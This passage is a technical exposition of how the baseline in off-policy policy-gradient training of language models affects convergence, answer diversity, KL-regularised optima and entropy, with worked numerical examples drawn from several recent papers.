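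Arnal and colleagues describe a phase transition at V^μ, where the support suddenly shrinks, usually to one response. Their formula allows the policy to reach that point earlier. From the logit update, the log-ratio of two responses, log(π(y)/π(z)), changes at the rate

a(y) − a(z) + Δ · (π(y) − π(z))

Suppose the policy already gives y almost every time. The lead of y over another response z then grows at a rate of about a(y) − a(z) + Δ. If this rate is positive for every other response z, the policy stays at y. Theorem 4.2 places this condition on the possible limits when V is above V^μ, and the same condition determines when a lower baseline leaves only one response. Both the pulls and Δ depend on V, whose total coefficient in the rate is 1 − μ(y) + μ(z). That coefficient is always positive, so raising the baseline makes it easier for any response, good or bad, to become the only one.

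### Losing a rare best answer

Suppose there are three responses with sampler probabilities μ = (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and rewards r = (0.9, 1, 0). Response A is good and common, B is the best but rare, and C is worthless. The sampler's mean reward is 0.64. At V = 0.3, the pulls are

- A: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- B: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07
- C: 0.3 × (−0.3) = −0.09

The positive pulls sum to 0.43, but the formula requires a sum of V^μ − V = 0.34. Subtracting τ = 0.045 from the pulls of A and B gives 0.315 and 0.025, and dividing by 0.34 gives probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07. The table shows the limits for several baselines when the policy starts as a copy of the sampler.

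| V | Δ | A | B | C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.64 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 0 | −0.64 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | −0.34 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.64 and above | 0 and above | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

The policy loses the best answer at V = 0.4, well below the sampler's mean reward. A developer watching only the mean reward would see it rise from 0.64 to 0.90 and might not notice that the best answer was gone.

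When the baseline V is above V^μ, the final policy depends on the starting policy. The lock-in condition holds for A from V = 0.4, for B above 0.72, and for C above 0.925. At V = 1, a policy that starts by giving C 95% of the time ends up giving only C, even though C has a reward of zero. A policy that starts as a copy of the sampler still converges to A.

Copying the sampler doesn't always protect against a bad result. For example, on a hard prompt, a sampler might give one wrong answer 60% of the time, another wrong answer 38% of the time and the correct answer 2% of the time. With rewards of 0 and 1, any baseline from 0 up to the mean of 0.02 leads to the correct answer. With V = 1 and a step size of 1, the policy moves away from the first wrong answer and towards the second, whose probability exceeds 95% after about 16 updates. The correct answer reaches about 3% and then declines, and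 the mean reward goes from 0.02 to zero. Arnal and colleagues warn that a baseline at or above V^μ can leave the policy worse than its sampler, as happens here. Only a baseline above V^μ can do this, because at V^μ the response with the largest pull always has a reward of at least the mean.

The formula also shows whether several equally good answers survive. Suppose the sampler gives one correct answer with probability 0.4, another with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer otherwise, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.5. At V = 0, the limit policy gives the two correct answers 80% and 20% of the time, the same proportions as the sampler. At V = 0.25, the split is 95% to 5%, and once V reaches 0.286, the rarer answer disappears, only because the sampler produced it less often. The policy's success rate is 1 in all three cases, so pass@1 and pass@k on this prompt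 do not reveal the difference.

### Repeated rounds

In practice, training doesn't stop at the first limit. Arnal and colleagues model a longer run as a series of rounds. In each round, the policy converges to its limit, and that limit becomes the sampler for the next round. Theorem 4.3 covers this procedure for a fixed V below the first sampler's mean reward:

- The mean reward never falls from one round to the next.
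- The probability concentrates exponentially fast on responses that share a single reward level.
- There is a threshold V₀ such that this level is the highest possible reward if and only if V < V₀.

The first result follows from the formula for the limit. On the support of the new policy π, one can solve the formula for r(y) and average over π, which gives

V^π = V + (V^μ − V) · Σ π(y)²/μ(y) + τ · Σ π(y)/μ(y)

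The first sum is at least 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and τ is never negative, so V^π is at least V^μ.

The proof by Arnal and colleagues also shows that any elimination takes place in the first round. All the survivors of that round have rewards above V, so in every later round V is below all the remaining rewards. From then on, τ is zero, and each round only multiplies the ratio between two responses by a constant:

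π_new(y)/π_new(z) = μ(y)/μ(z) · (r(y) − V)/(r(z) − V)

In the example with A, B and C, the threshold V₀ is 0.4. If V is below 0.4, B remains after the first round and gradually takes over, since each round multiplies the ratio of B to A by (1 − V)/(0.9 − V). If V is 0.4 or higher, B's probability falls to zero in the first round and stays there.

The same factor explains why a very low baseline is slow. At V = 0, the factor is 1.11, and B overtakes A in round 18. At V = −1, it is 1.05, and B takes 35 rounds. At V = −10, it is 1.009, and B takes 197 rounds. As V goes to minus infinity, the factor approaches 1, so each round's policy approaches the one it sampled from. Very low baselines also need smaller steps, because the convergence proof requires a step size below 1/(V^μ − V).

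A low baseline also slows convergence within a round. At V = 0, with rewards of 0 and 1, failures lose probability only because successes gain it. With one success and one failure, each drawn half the time, the failure's probability falls roughly like 1/t after t steps, whereas it falls exponentially with a baseline between 0 and V^μ. Arnal and colleagues therefore see a trade-off between fast convergence and the risk of losing the best answer. They conclude that the baseline should be lower when a round has more updates, because more updates bring the policy closer to the limit. The policy never quite reaches the limit in real training, where the number of updates per round is limited.

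In language models, every prompt has its own V^μ, so Arnal and colleagues add a fixed offset to each prompt's group mean, which makes Δ the same across prompts. Theorem 4.3 assumes a constant V, but this baseline rises as the model improves, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't strictly carry over to later rounds. Without the offset, the group mean has Δ = 0 on average, which is where the brake disappears. A developer who reuses old samples with an ordinary group-mean baseline and no correction therefore trains at the edge of the collapse region, or inside it by the standard of the example above.

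The theorems also treat each prompt as a separate problem, but in a language model, training on one prompt changes the answers to others. Arnal and colleagues expect the loss of diversity to do more damage in a language model than in a bandit, where a single good answer is enough, because it could make the model severely overfit the training prompts. Their bandit and language-model experiments both show a collapse once the baseline reaches the sampler's mean.

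### Failures with no stopping point

Le Roux and colleagues also trace the instability of off-policy REINFORCE to the failures in the data, but they propose a different remedy. With rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline, the uncorrected update maximises

Σ over successes of μ(y) log π(y) − Σ over failures of μ(y) log π(y)

The first sum is highest when the policy produces the sampler's successes in the same proportions as the sampler does, so learning from successes stops at that point. The second sum has no upper limit, because −log π(y) goes to infinity as the probability of a failed response y approaches zero. Lowering that probability therefore always increases the objective.

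This problem is self-limiting in on-policy training, because a response that has become rare is seldom sampled again. But a fixed sampler keeps producing it as often as before. In the logit update for AsymRE, the second term vanishes as π(y) approaches zero, but the first term, μ(y)(r(y) − V), remains. At V = 0.3 in the example, the logit of response C falls by 0.09 at every step, even after its probability has become negligible.

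This divergence is consistent with the theorem that the policy converges for any baseline. In the proof by Arnal and colleagues, the probabilities converge while the logit of any eliminated response with a negative pull goes to minus infinity. This is harmless when each response has its own logit. But a language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so endlessly pushing down one bad response also keeps changing the weights that produce good ones. Le Roux and colleagues describe this as a destructive force on the parameters that eventually produces degenerate text.

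They also ask how far a baseline can help. Writing c for the baseline, they express the loss that the update minimises as

constant + R⁺ · KL(μ⁺‖π) − R⁻ · KL(μ⁻‖π) − c · KL(μ‖π)

Here μ⁺ is the sampler restricted to responses with positive rewards and reweighted by the size of those rewards, and R⁺ is their total weight. μ⁻ and R⁻ are the equivalents for negative rewards. The third term causes the instability, because minimising it drives the policy away from the failures without limit. A negative c pulls the policy back towards the sampler, but in general this cancels the instability completely only when c is as low as the lowest reward. For rewards of 1 and −1, c would have to be −1, which gives failures zero weight, so the policy learns nothing from them.

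By this standard, the small negative offset that Arnal and colleagues suggest isn't enough, because failures still have a negative weight and the objective has no maximum. Arnal and colleagues guarantee that the policy improves when each response has its own logit, while Le Roux and colleagues want an objective that cannot grow without limit, whatever the parameters are. Neither result proves whether a language model trained with a slightly low baseline will stay stable or fail.

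### Tapered importance weights

As an alternative to lowering the baseline, Le Roux and colleagues let the push on a failure fade as the policy abandons it. Their algorithm, tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), uses the update

Σ over successes of μ(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) + Σ over failures of μ(y) · min(π(y)/μ(y), 1) · r(y) ∇log π(y)

where successes are responses with a reward of zero or more. Successes keep their full weight, as in supervised training. A failure has full weight while the policy produces it at least as often as the sampler does. Below that point, μ(y) times the ratio is just π(y), so the push shrinks in proportion to the response's probability, as it would on-policy.

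The paper presents several methods as choices of the weight on each kind of response. In the table, w is the ratio π(y)/μ(y).

| Method | Weight on successes | Weight on failures | Weight on a failure the policy has abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on successes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncorrected REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact importance sampling | w | w | near 0 |
| Truncated importance sampling | min(w, 1) | min(w, 1) | near 0 |
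| TOPR | 1 | min(w, 1) | near 0 |

With importance sampling, a correct answer that the policy rarely gives has a ratio near zero, so the policy learns very little from it. TOPR gives such an answer full weight, so the policy can recover an answer it has almost stopped giving. For incorrect answers, TOPR caps the ratio at 1 so that a few samples with huge ratios do not dominate the update.

Le Roux and colleagues prove that the TOPR objective has an upper bound. If the weight on failures had any lower limit above zero, the objective would again have no upper bound whenever some rewards are negative.

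For rewards of 1 and −1, the part of TOPR's objective for successes is highest when the policy gives only correct answers, in the sampler's proportions. The part for failures is highest when their probability is zero. The sampler restricted to its correct answers satisfies both conditions. A baseline between −1 and 1 rescales the two parts but doesn't move this optimum, so with one logit per response, TOPR's best policy keeps even rare correct answers. In the earlier example with two correct answers, that policy is the 80–20 split for any such baseline.

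Supervised training on successes has the same optimum, so in this simple setting the failures can only affect how the policy reaches it, including how fast. With one correct and one wrong response and a success rate of p, the ratio of failures to successes eventually falls about 1 + 1/p times as fast under TOPR as under supervised training, or about 11 times as fast for p = 0.1.

Long responses may weaken this advantage, because the ratio is a product over all tokens. If the policy gives each token of a 1,000-token failure 1% less probability than the sampler did, the ratio is about 0.00004. The failure then barely affects the update, so TOPR becomes close to supervised training on the successes.

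In TOPR, the baseline acts mainly as a way to rebalance the data. With rewards of 1 and −1, it gives successes the weight 1 − c and failures the weight 1 + c. If a fraction p of the samples is correct, the effective fraction becomes

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c))

Raising c from 0 to 0.8 lowers the effective fraction of correct answers in a half-correct dataset from 50% to 10%. Le Roux and colleagues got their best accuracy on mathematics problems with effective fractions of about 10–20%, which for a balanced dataset means a baseline far above the mean reward. The advice to use a low baseline off-policy therefore depends on leaving the failures untapered.

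Truncation alone doesn't make the baseline cancel. When importance sampling caps every ratio at b, for successes as well as failures, raising the baseline by Δ adds

Δ · Σ max(π(y) − b·μ(y), 0) · ∇log π(y)

to the average update. The sum includes only responses whose probability has grown to more than b times the sampler's, and a higher baseline raises them further. For μ = (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), π = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and b = 1, an offset of 0.1 adds (0.004, −0.002, −0.002) to the logits, compared with (0.02, 0, −0.02) without ratios and nothing with exact ones. Le Roux and colleagues note that this effect, which makes the policy more deterministic, comes only from the clipping and opposes the one that Chung and colleagues found, which comes from the randomness of individual draws.

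## Relative-entropy objectives: when the baseline is no longer free

The theorems so far identify no single correct baseline for training on old samples without importance weights. Training is slow with a low baseline, while a high one can make the policy lose some answers. With a KL penalty towards a reference model, one baseline value leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever distribution produced the samples. Any other baseline still moves the policy towards or away from that distribution, but the penalty limits how far.

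### The soft value

The objective is the expected reward minus the penalty:

J_β(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues find the best policy by rewriting the objective as

J_β(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*), with π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is zero when π = π\*. So π\* is the best policy, and β log Z is the highest value that any policy can reach for the prompt. This value is the soft value, V\*.

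Taking the logarithm of the formula for π\* and rearranging gives

r(y) − β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) = V\* for every response y

The left-hand side is the regularised return, the reward minus the response's share of the penalty. At the optimum, this return is the same for good and bad responses. If it weren't, moving a little probability from a response with a lower return to one with a higher return would improve the objective.

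In the opening example, π₀ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), A and C are correct, and B is wrong. With β = 0.5, the best policy is (0.81, 0.05, 0.14) and the soft value is 0.85. The relative-entropy term subtracts 0.15 from a correct answer's reward of 1 because its probability rose, and adds 0.85 to the wrong answer's reward of 0 because its probability fell. A is six times as likely as C, as it was under π₀.

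Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-reward answers. The other answers have lower rewards, so no baseline can make every answer's advantage zero.

### Which baselines leave the optimum in place

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* studies average updates of the form

E_μ[ω(y) · (R_π(y) − V) · ∇log π(y)]

where R_π(y) is the regularised return under the current policy and ω(y) is a weight, such as an importance ratio. An update is consistent, in the paper's terminology, if π\* is a stationary point, so that a policy at the optimum stays there on average. This is a weaker requirement than following the true gradient everywhere, and it doesn't guarantee that training reaches π\*.

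With one logit per response, the logit of y is stationary when

μ(y) · ω(y) · (R_π(y) − V) = S · π(y)

where S is the sum of the left-hand side over all responses. At π\*, R_π(y) − V equals V\* − V for every response. If V = V\*, both sides are zero and the weights don't matter. If V is anything else, the weights must be proportional to π\*(y)/μ(y), the importance ratio of the whole response.

The paper proves the same result for text generated token by token, where the variance of this ratio typically grows exponentially with the length of the text. Without weights, a wrong baseline leaves π\* stationary only if the sampler is already π\*.

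The soft value V\* does not need to be known in advance. At the optimal policy π\*, every regularised return equals V\*, so the group mean of the regularised returns also equals V\*, whichever policy generated the samples.

If the baseline is the group mean of the plain reward, the advantages are not zero at the optimum. In the example, if the reference is also the sampler, the mean reward is 0.7, so every response has an advantage of 0.15 at the optimum. The average update then changes the logits by about (−0.03, +0.04, −0.01) times the step size, which raises the logit of the wrong answer B.

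The proof requires deterministic transitions, meaning that the model's chosen token fully determines the next context. Ordinary text generation satisfies this. When a tool or a person replies unpredictably, the equality holds only on average over the replies, and π\* is generally no longer stationary. The condition also applies only to training with a KL penalty.

### The update as variance minimisation

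Because the regularised return is constant at the optimum, its variance there is zero. Differentiating the variance under a fixed sampler gives

∇Var_μ(R_π) = −2β · E_μ[(R_π(y) − E_μ[R_π]) · ∇log π(y)]

The right-hand side is −2β times the uncorrected update with the group-mean baseline. That update therefore performs gradient descent on the variance, a loss that has a minimum and doesn't require samples from the current policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* credits an earlier paper by Tang and colleagues with studying this variance as a training loss.

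This loss avoids the problem that Le Roux and colleagues identified, in which training keeps lowering the probability of failed answers indefinitely. As a wrong answer's probability falls, the term −β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) grows, which raises the answer's regularised return. Once that return reaches the group mean, the update stops lowering the probability, and if the probability falls further, the update raises it. In the example, the downward push stops when B's probability is about 5%.

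The same loss can also be interpreted as value-based. A value-based method would learn an estimate of each prompt's soft value by minimising the squared gap between that estimate and the regularised return. The best constant estimate is the mean of the regularised return, and the remaining squared error is its variance, so the group mean replaces a learned value model.

### Lowering the baseline as pessimism

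A variance computed from samples contains no information about answers the sampler never gives. If the sampler in the example gives only A and B, the variance is zero for every policy that gives A about 14.8 times as often as B. This includes a policy that gives C 90% of the time, whether or not C is correct.

The paper's first guarantee excludes such cases by assumption. It bounds how far the policy that minimises the sample variance can fall short of π\*, and the bound shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. It requires all-policy coverage: the sampler must cover the responses of every policy that training could produce. The measure of coverage is the χ² divergence,

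χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(y) · (p(y)/q(y) − 1)²

For a policy that always gives one response y, χ²(π‖μ) is 1/μ(y) − 1. If the sampler μ gives y once in a million draws, the divergence is about a million. Most of a language model's possible responses are far rarer than that, so this assumption is very strong.

Lowering the baseline weakens the requirement. In this setting, let Δ be the baseline minus the sampler's mean regularised return. By the identity for a shifted baseline, the update now minimises

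Var_μ(R_π)/(2β) − Δ · KL(μ‖π)

A negative Δ also trains the policy to imitate the sampler. When the sampler never gives C, any probability on C now takes probability away from sampled answers and raises the loss, so the best policy never gives C either.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* calls this caution about sparse data "pessimism". The paper proves that, under certain conditions, lowering the baseline solves a game against an adversary. The adversary picks a reward model that fits the sampled rewards but makes the policy look as bad as possible relative to the sampler, and the policy maximises its value under that model.

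The guarantee needs only single-policy coverage. The trained policy is at most slightly worse than any comparison policy that the sampler covers well, with a gap that again shrinks like 1/√n. The guarantee therefore applies to π\* if the data cover it, even if they don't cover many bad policies. The proof assumes that the set of available policies contains every geometric mixture of its members. Policies with a separate logit for each response satisfy this because geometric mixing just averages their logits, but neural networks may not.

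Pessimism reduces diversity because it keeps the answers that the sampler gives and suppresses the rest, including correct ones that the reference model could have produced.

The offset in the theorem is small and shrinks as the data grow. With m responses to each of n prompts, it is −(m − 1)/(2m√n), or about −0.005 for 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The shift of about 0.1 that Arnal and colleagues suggest would correspond to only 22 prompts. The constants in such theorems aren't tuned for practice, so this mismatch isn't evidence against their suggestion. But a fixed shift, unlike the one in the theorem, keeps the policy away from π\* however much data there is. The guarantees also describe the exact minimiser of a loss, which a training run may not find.

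### What a fixed offset does to the optimum

For a fixed Δ, the stationary policy satisfies

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + Δ · π(y)/μ(y) = the same constant for every y

When Δ is negative, this condition also determines the policy that maximises J_β(π) − (|Δ|/2) χ²(π‖μ). A baseline that is too low therefore gives the same optimum as adding a penalty on answers that have become much more likely than they were under the sampler.

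Suppose the reference gives two correct answers 25% of the time each and a wrong answer 50% of the time. The samples come from a different distribution, which gives the first correct answer 40% of the time, the second 10% and the wrong one 50%. With β = 0.5, the stationary policies are:

| Δ | Correct, common in the samples | Correct, rare in the samples | Wrong | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1.01 |
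| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

At Δ = 0, the policy restores the reference's equal split, even though the samples contain four times as many copies of one answer as of the other. The low baseline moves the policy part of the way back to the sampler's split. The high baseline moves it past the equal split in the other direction, so that it concentrates on the answer the sampler produced less often.

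So a high baseline narrows the policy here too, but it doesn't eliminate any answer the sampler gives. As such an answer's probability approaches zero, the variance grows with the square of its log-probability, while the term −Δ · KL(μ‖π) falls only in proportion to the log-probability, so the variance eventually outweighs it. Without a KL penalty, nothing comparable stops the collapse.

### Mirror descent with the mean reward

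A baseline that is too low can also come from an approximation. Policy mirror descent trains in rounds. In each round, the current policy π_t is both the sampler and the reference, and the aim is the best policy for the reward minus β · KL(π‖π_t). That policy satisfies

log(π(y)/π_t(y)) = (r(y) − V\*)/β

so an algorithm can fit it by regression, adjusting the model until its log-ratios match the right-hand side on the sampled responses. The difficulty is the soft value V\*, or equivalently the log-partition term log Z, which a handful of samples estimates poorly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 and K2 models used a simpler method that replaces V\* with the mean reward. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, work out what this method optimises.

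The mean reward is a good approximation to the soft value V\* only when β is large. With rewards of 0 and 1, a success rate of 10% and β = 0.5, the soft value is 0.5 · ln(0.9 + 0.1 · e²), or about 0.25, while the mean is 0.10. With the mean in place of V\*, the regression target makes each correct answer 6.0 times as likely and each wrong one 0.82 times as likely, so the probabilities would sum to 134%.

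No policy can meet these targets, so the regression fits them only approximately and reduces the largest increases most. Correct answers become 3.5 times as likely, compared with 4.5 times in the exact solution, and the success rate rises to 35% instead of 45%.

Xu and colleagues prove that this compromise is the exact solution of a different problem, which adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. The soft-value condition explains why. The gradient of the regression loss is, up to a constant factor, an uncorrected policy-gradient update on the regularised return, with the plain mean reward as its baseline. The sampler's mean regularised return is the mean reward plus β · KL(π_t‖π), so the baseline is too low by that amount. The offset Δ is zero at the start of a round and becomes more negative as the policy moves away from π_t, ending at −0.08 in the example. As with any lowered baseline, the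 weight of the χ² penalty is half the size of the offset, or 0.04.

The extra penalty matters most when β is small. For a success rate p, its weight approaches p(1 − p)/2 as β goes to zero, so the method still restrains the policy when the KL penalty has almost vanished. Moving all probability to the correct answers makes the χ² divergence (1 − p)/p, so the extra penalty for that move is about (1 − p)²/2. This is 0.41 at a success rate of 10% and 0.13 at 50%, so the method restrains the policy most on hard prompts. At β = 0.05 and a success rate of 10%, one exact round reduces the probability of wrong answers to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of its former value. With the mean reward as the baseline, they keep 11% of it.

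Estimation error makes the difference larger. Suppose a group has 16 responses, and the target log-probability of a wrong answer depends on the other 15. If none of them is correct, both methods leave the target unchanged. If one happens to be correct and β = 0.05, the mean-reward method lowers the target by 1.3, while the method that estimates the log-partition term lowers it by 17, which would nearly eliminate the wrong answer.

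Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on mathematics problems, making 16 updates on each batch of samples. On the AIME 2024 and 2025 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged between 17.6% and 19.6% with the mean-reward method, depending on β. GRPO reached 13.8% with the same sample reuse, and on-policy training reached 18.5% but took 4.6 times as long per token. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the mean-reward method's best score was 44.0%. GSPO, a GRPO variant designed for greater stability, also scored 44.0%, while GRPO scored 32.2%. Training with the estimated log-partition term was very unstable and could collapse, even with a much larger β.

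These results support the stability claim, but average accuracy doesn't show how varied the correct answers were. In theory, with rewards of 0 and 1, an exact round multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so a rare correct answer keeps its share among correct answers. This is also true of the mean-reward method. However, the reference moves with the policy, so T exact rounds of mirror descent with the true soft value give the same policy as one round with a penalty of β/T. The penalty therefore protects lower-reward answers less as training continues, which matters if the reward is graded and several answers of slightly different quality are worth keeping.

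### Baselines in distribution matching

Before KL-penalised training became standard for reasoning models, researchers also tried specifying the desired distribution directly. In distribution matching, the developer defines a score P(y) for every text, and the target is p(y) = P(y)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the scores. For example, the target might be the original model's distribution restricted to texts about science, with the requirement that half of them mention a woman. Ordinary reward maximisation cannot express the 50% requirement, because it applies to the distribution as a whole and no single text can satisfy or violate it.

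Distributional policy gradients, the method that Korbak and colleagues studied, minimise KL(p‖π). The update has the same form as REINFORCE, with P(y)/π(y) in place of the reward. This quantity is never negative, so without a baseline no sample is ever pushed down, even if the model already produces it far too often. Korbak and colleagues subtract the average of P(y)/π(y) under the policy, which is simply Z. The advantage is then

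P(y)/π(y) − Z = Z · (p(y)/π(y) − 1)

which is negative exactly when the policy gives y more often than the target does. A text that is twice as common as it should be gets an advantage of −Z/2, and one that is half as common as it should be gets +Z. Because Z doesn't change during training, an algorithm can estimate it from all the samples it has ever drawn. On-policy, this baseline cancels from the average update as usual, so the pushing down affects only individual steps.

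When the samples come from another distribution μ, the score becomes P(y)/μ(y). Subtracting the constant Z would then change the logits by Z · (p − μ) on average. This change doesn't depend on the policy, so it would continue even after the policy matched the target. Korbak and colleagues instead subtract Z · π(y)/μ(y), which makes the average change Z · (p − π), and this is zero once the policy matches the target. Like the soft value, this baseline makes every advantage zero at the optimum, whichever distribution the samples come from.

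They tested the method on GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) with ten tasks, such as including the word "amazing" or balancing topics. Adding the baseline reduced the variance of the updates and brought the model closer to the target. On the "amazing" task with batches of 256 samples, the model trained with a baseline used the word in half of its texts after a million samples, a rate the model without one never reached. Plain REINFORCE met the requirements quickly, but its texts lost much of their variety. Adding a KL penalty limited the drift from the original model, but variety still fell and training was unstable. Distribution matching preserved variety with or without the baseline, so the baseline wasn't the main reason its texts were more varied than those of the other methods.

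### Does the direction of the divergence cause collapse?

A common explanation for such results is the direction of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues prove that maximising reward minus the KL penalty is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π\*). Distribution matching instead minimises KL(p‖π). Dropping an answer makes KL(p‖π) infinite but can leave KL(π‖p) small, so on this view the KL penalty produces collapse because its objective may penalise dropping an answer only slightly.

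But both divergences are zero when the policy equals the target and positive otherwise, so if the model can represent the target, they have the same optimum, and it keeps all of the target's answers. The direction matters when the model cannot represent the target or when training stops early, and both are likely in a language model. The GPT-2 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction. On the tasks that required every text to have some feature, such as a certain word, the targets of the KL penalty and of distribution matching both keep the original model's proportions among the texts that have it. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective therefore keeps the variety that was lost in training, and unstable training may explain the loss just as well as the direction does.

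Results from 2026 on low baselines also make the direction of the divergence look less decisive. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* describes lowering the baseline as adding KL(μ‖π), which penalises dropping the sampler's answers. Xu and colleagues describe the low baseline in mirror descent as adding χ²(π‖π_t), which reverses the order of policy and sampler and mainly penalises making an answer much more likely. Both descriptions lead to the same stationary policy, because probability taken from one answer has to go to another.

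How narrow the target itself is often matters more. Under the usual penalty,

π\*(y)/π\*(z) = π₀(y)/π₀(z) · exp((r(y) − r(z))/β)

Under π\*, two equally good answers keep the proportions they had in the reference. The penalty therefore breaks the ties that Sinha and colleagues blame for collapse under plain expected reward, but it cannot make a rare answer common. If the reference gives one correct answer 99 times as often as another, so does π\*.

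Small differences in reward are more dangerous. With β = 0.01 and two answers that are equally likely under the reference, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Here the direction of the penalty does change the optimum. If the objective instead subtracts β · KL(π₀‖π), the best policy is

π(y) = β · π₀(y)/(c − r(y))

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. With the same numbers, the better answer gets 95% and the other keeps 5%.

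## Entropy theory: how the sampler decides the direction of the effect

The off-policy theorems describe where training ends when the samples come from a fixed distribution. They don't cover samplers that change along with the policy. Text-generation software often excludes the least likely tokens or changes the temperature, which controls how predictable the model's choices are. Even newly generated samples can then follow a different distribution from the policy, while the learner computes gradients for the unaltered policy. To find out what a baseline does here, researchers calculate how much one small update changes the policy's entropy.

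### The entropy change from one update

Take a single token choice, with a softmax policy π and logits z. Changing the logit of token v changes every probability: π(v) changes at the rate π(v)(1 − π(v)), and the probability of any other token w at the rate −π(w)π(v). Substituting these rates into the derivative of H = −Σ π(w) log π(w) gives

∂H/∂z(v) = −u(v), with u(v) = π(v) · (log π(v) + H)

The bracket is positive when π(v) is above e^−H. Raising a token's logit therefore lowers the entropy if the token's probability is above this threshold and increases the entropy if it is below.

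Drawing token a changes the logits by α · (r(a) − V) · (one-hot of a − π). Multiplying each logit's change by −u and adding up the results gives

ΔH ≈ −α · (r(a) − V) · Φ(a), with Φ(a) = u(a) − Σ π(v)u(v)

This is a first-order formula, which means that it ignores terms proportional to α² and higher powers. In the opening example, with π = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and an entropy of 0.898, the values are:

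| Response | π | u | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.232 | 0.134 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.092 | −0.190 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.140 | −0.238 |

A positive advantage lowers entropy if the draw was A and raises it if the draw was B or C. A negative advantage does the reverse. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula. As a rule of thumb, it counts a token as common if its probability is above e^−H, which is 0.41 here. The exact condition, Φ(a) > 0, is slightly stricter because Σ π(v)u(v) is never negative. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar expansion to GRPO. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls a sampled token's signed effect on entropy its entropy polarity.

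### The covariance account of on-policy training

When the samples come from the policy, the average of Φ is zero, because Φ is u minus its own average. In the example, A comes up 60% of the time and lowers the entropy by 0.134 per unit of advantage. B and C come up less often but raise it by more. Weighted by frequency, A's decrease and the combined increase from B and C are each about 0.081, so they cancel. A constant shift of the baseline therefore has no first-order effect on the expected entropy.

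The remaining effect depends on whether the policy already favours the responses with high rewards. With the mean reward as V, the average change in the logit of v is α · π(v) · (r(v) − V), so the average entropy change is

ΔH ≈ −α · Σ π(v) · (log π(v) + H) · π(v) · (r(v) − V)

= −α · Cov_π(log π, π · (r − V))

The second line holds because −H is the average of log π. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this covariance formula, adapting an earlier analysis by Liu. For the natural gradient, the second argument of the covariance is r − V.

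In the example, where A and C are correct, the formula predicts that entropy falls by 0.057 at a step size of 1. If B were the only correct response, entropy would rise by the same amount. Cui and colleagues argue that language models are usually more confident in their correct answers, which makes the covariance positive and entropy fall. They checked this by training Qwen2.5-7B on-policy with GRPO. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was higher on easy prompts. It was largest early in training, when entropy fell fastest. The check compares trends rather than exact amounts, because they treated each response as a single action and divided its log-probability by its length, which the theorem doesn't do.

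The covariance formula is easy to misuse when studying baselines because it assumes that the advantages average to zero under the policy, as *CE-GPPO* (2025) states in its derivation. In the example, inserting a constant advantage of 1 gives a predicted entropy fall of 0.098, although the true first-order effect is zero. Subtracting the mean advantage first avoids this error.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* that a positive advantage lowers entropy and a negative one raises it, provided that the sampled token or response is probable enough. They report that responses from Qwen3-4B-Base meet this condition on average. The theorem is compatible with the cancellation, though the two may seem to conflict, because the typical draw doesn't determine the average. In the example, the most common draw, A, meets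 the condition, but the rarer draws have larger effects in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues also found that the model was more confident in its positive-advantage responses than in the others. They use this to explain why entropy falls even when advantages average to zero, which agrees with the covariance account.

These derivations of the covariance formula give every token its own logit. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption and obtain

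ΔH ≈ −α · E[(r(a) − V) · (log π(a′) + H) · ∇log π(a) · ∇log π(a′)]

where a and a′ are independent draws from the policy and the last two factors form a dot product. The baseline cancels here too, as in the original proof, so the result holds for a full language model with shared parameters.

### The sign law for altered samplers

When the draws come from another sampler μ, the average of Φ is generally not zero. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, an October 2026 preprint, call this average the sharpness gap:

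δ(μ) = Σ μ(a)Φ(a) = Σ μ(a)u(a) − Σ π(a)u(a)

Writing the baseline as the sampler's mean reward plus the offset Δ splits the average entropy change into two parts:

ΔH ≈ −α · Cov_μ(r, Φ) + α · Δ · δ(μ)

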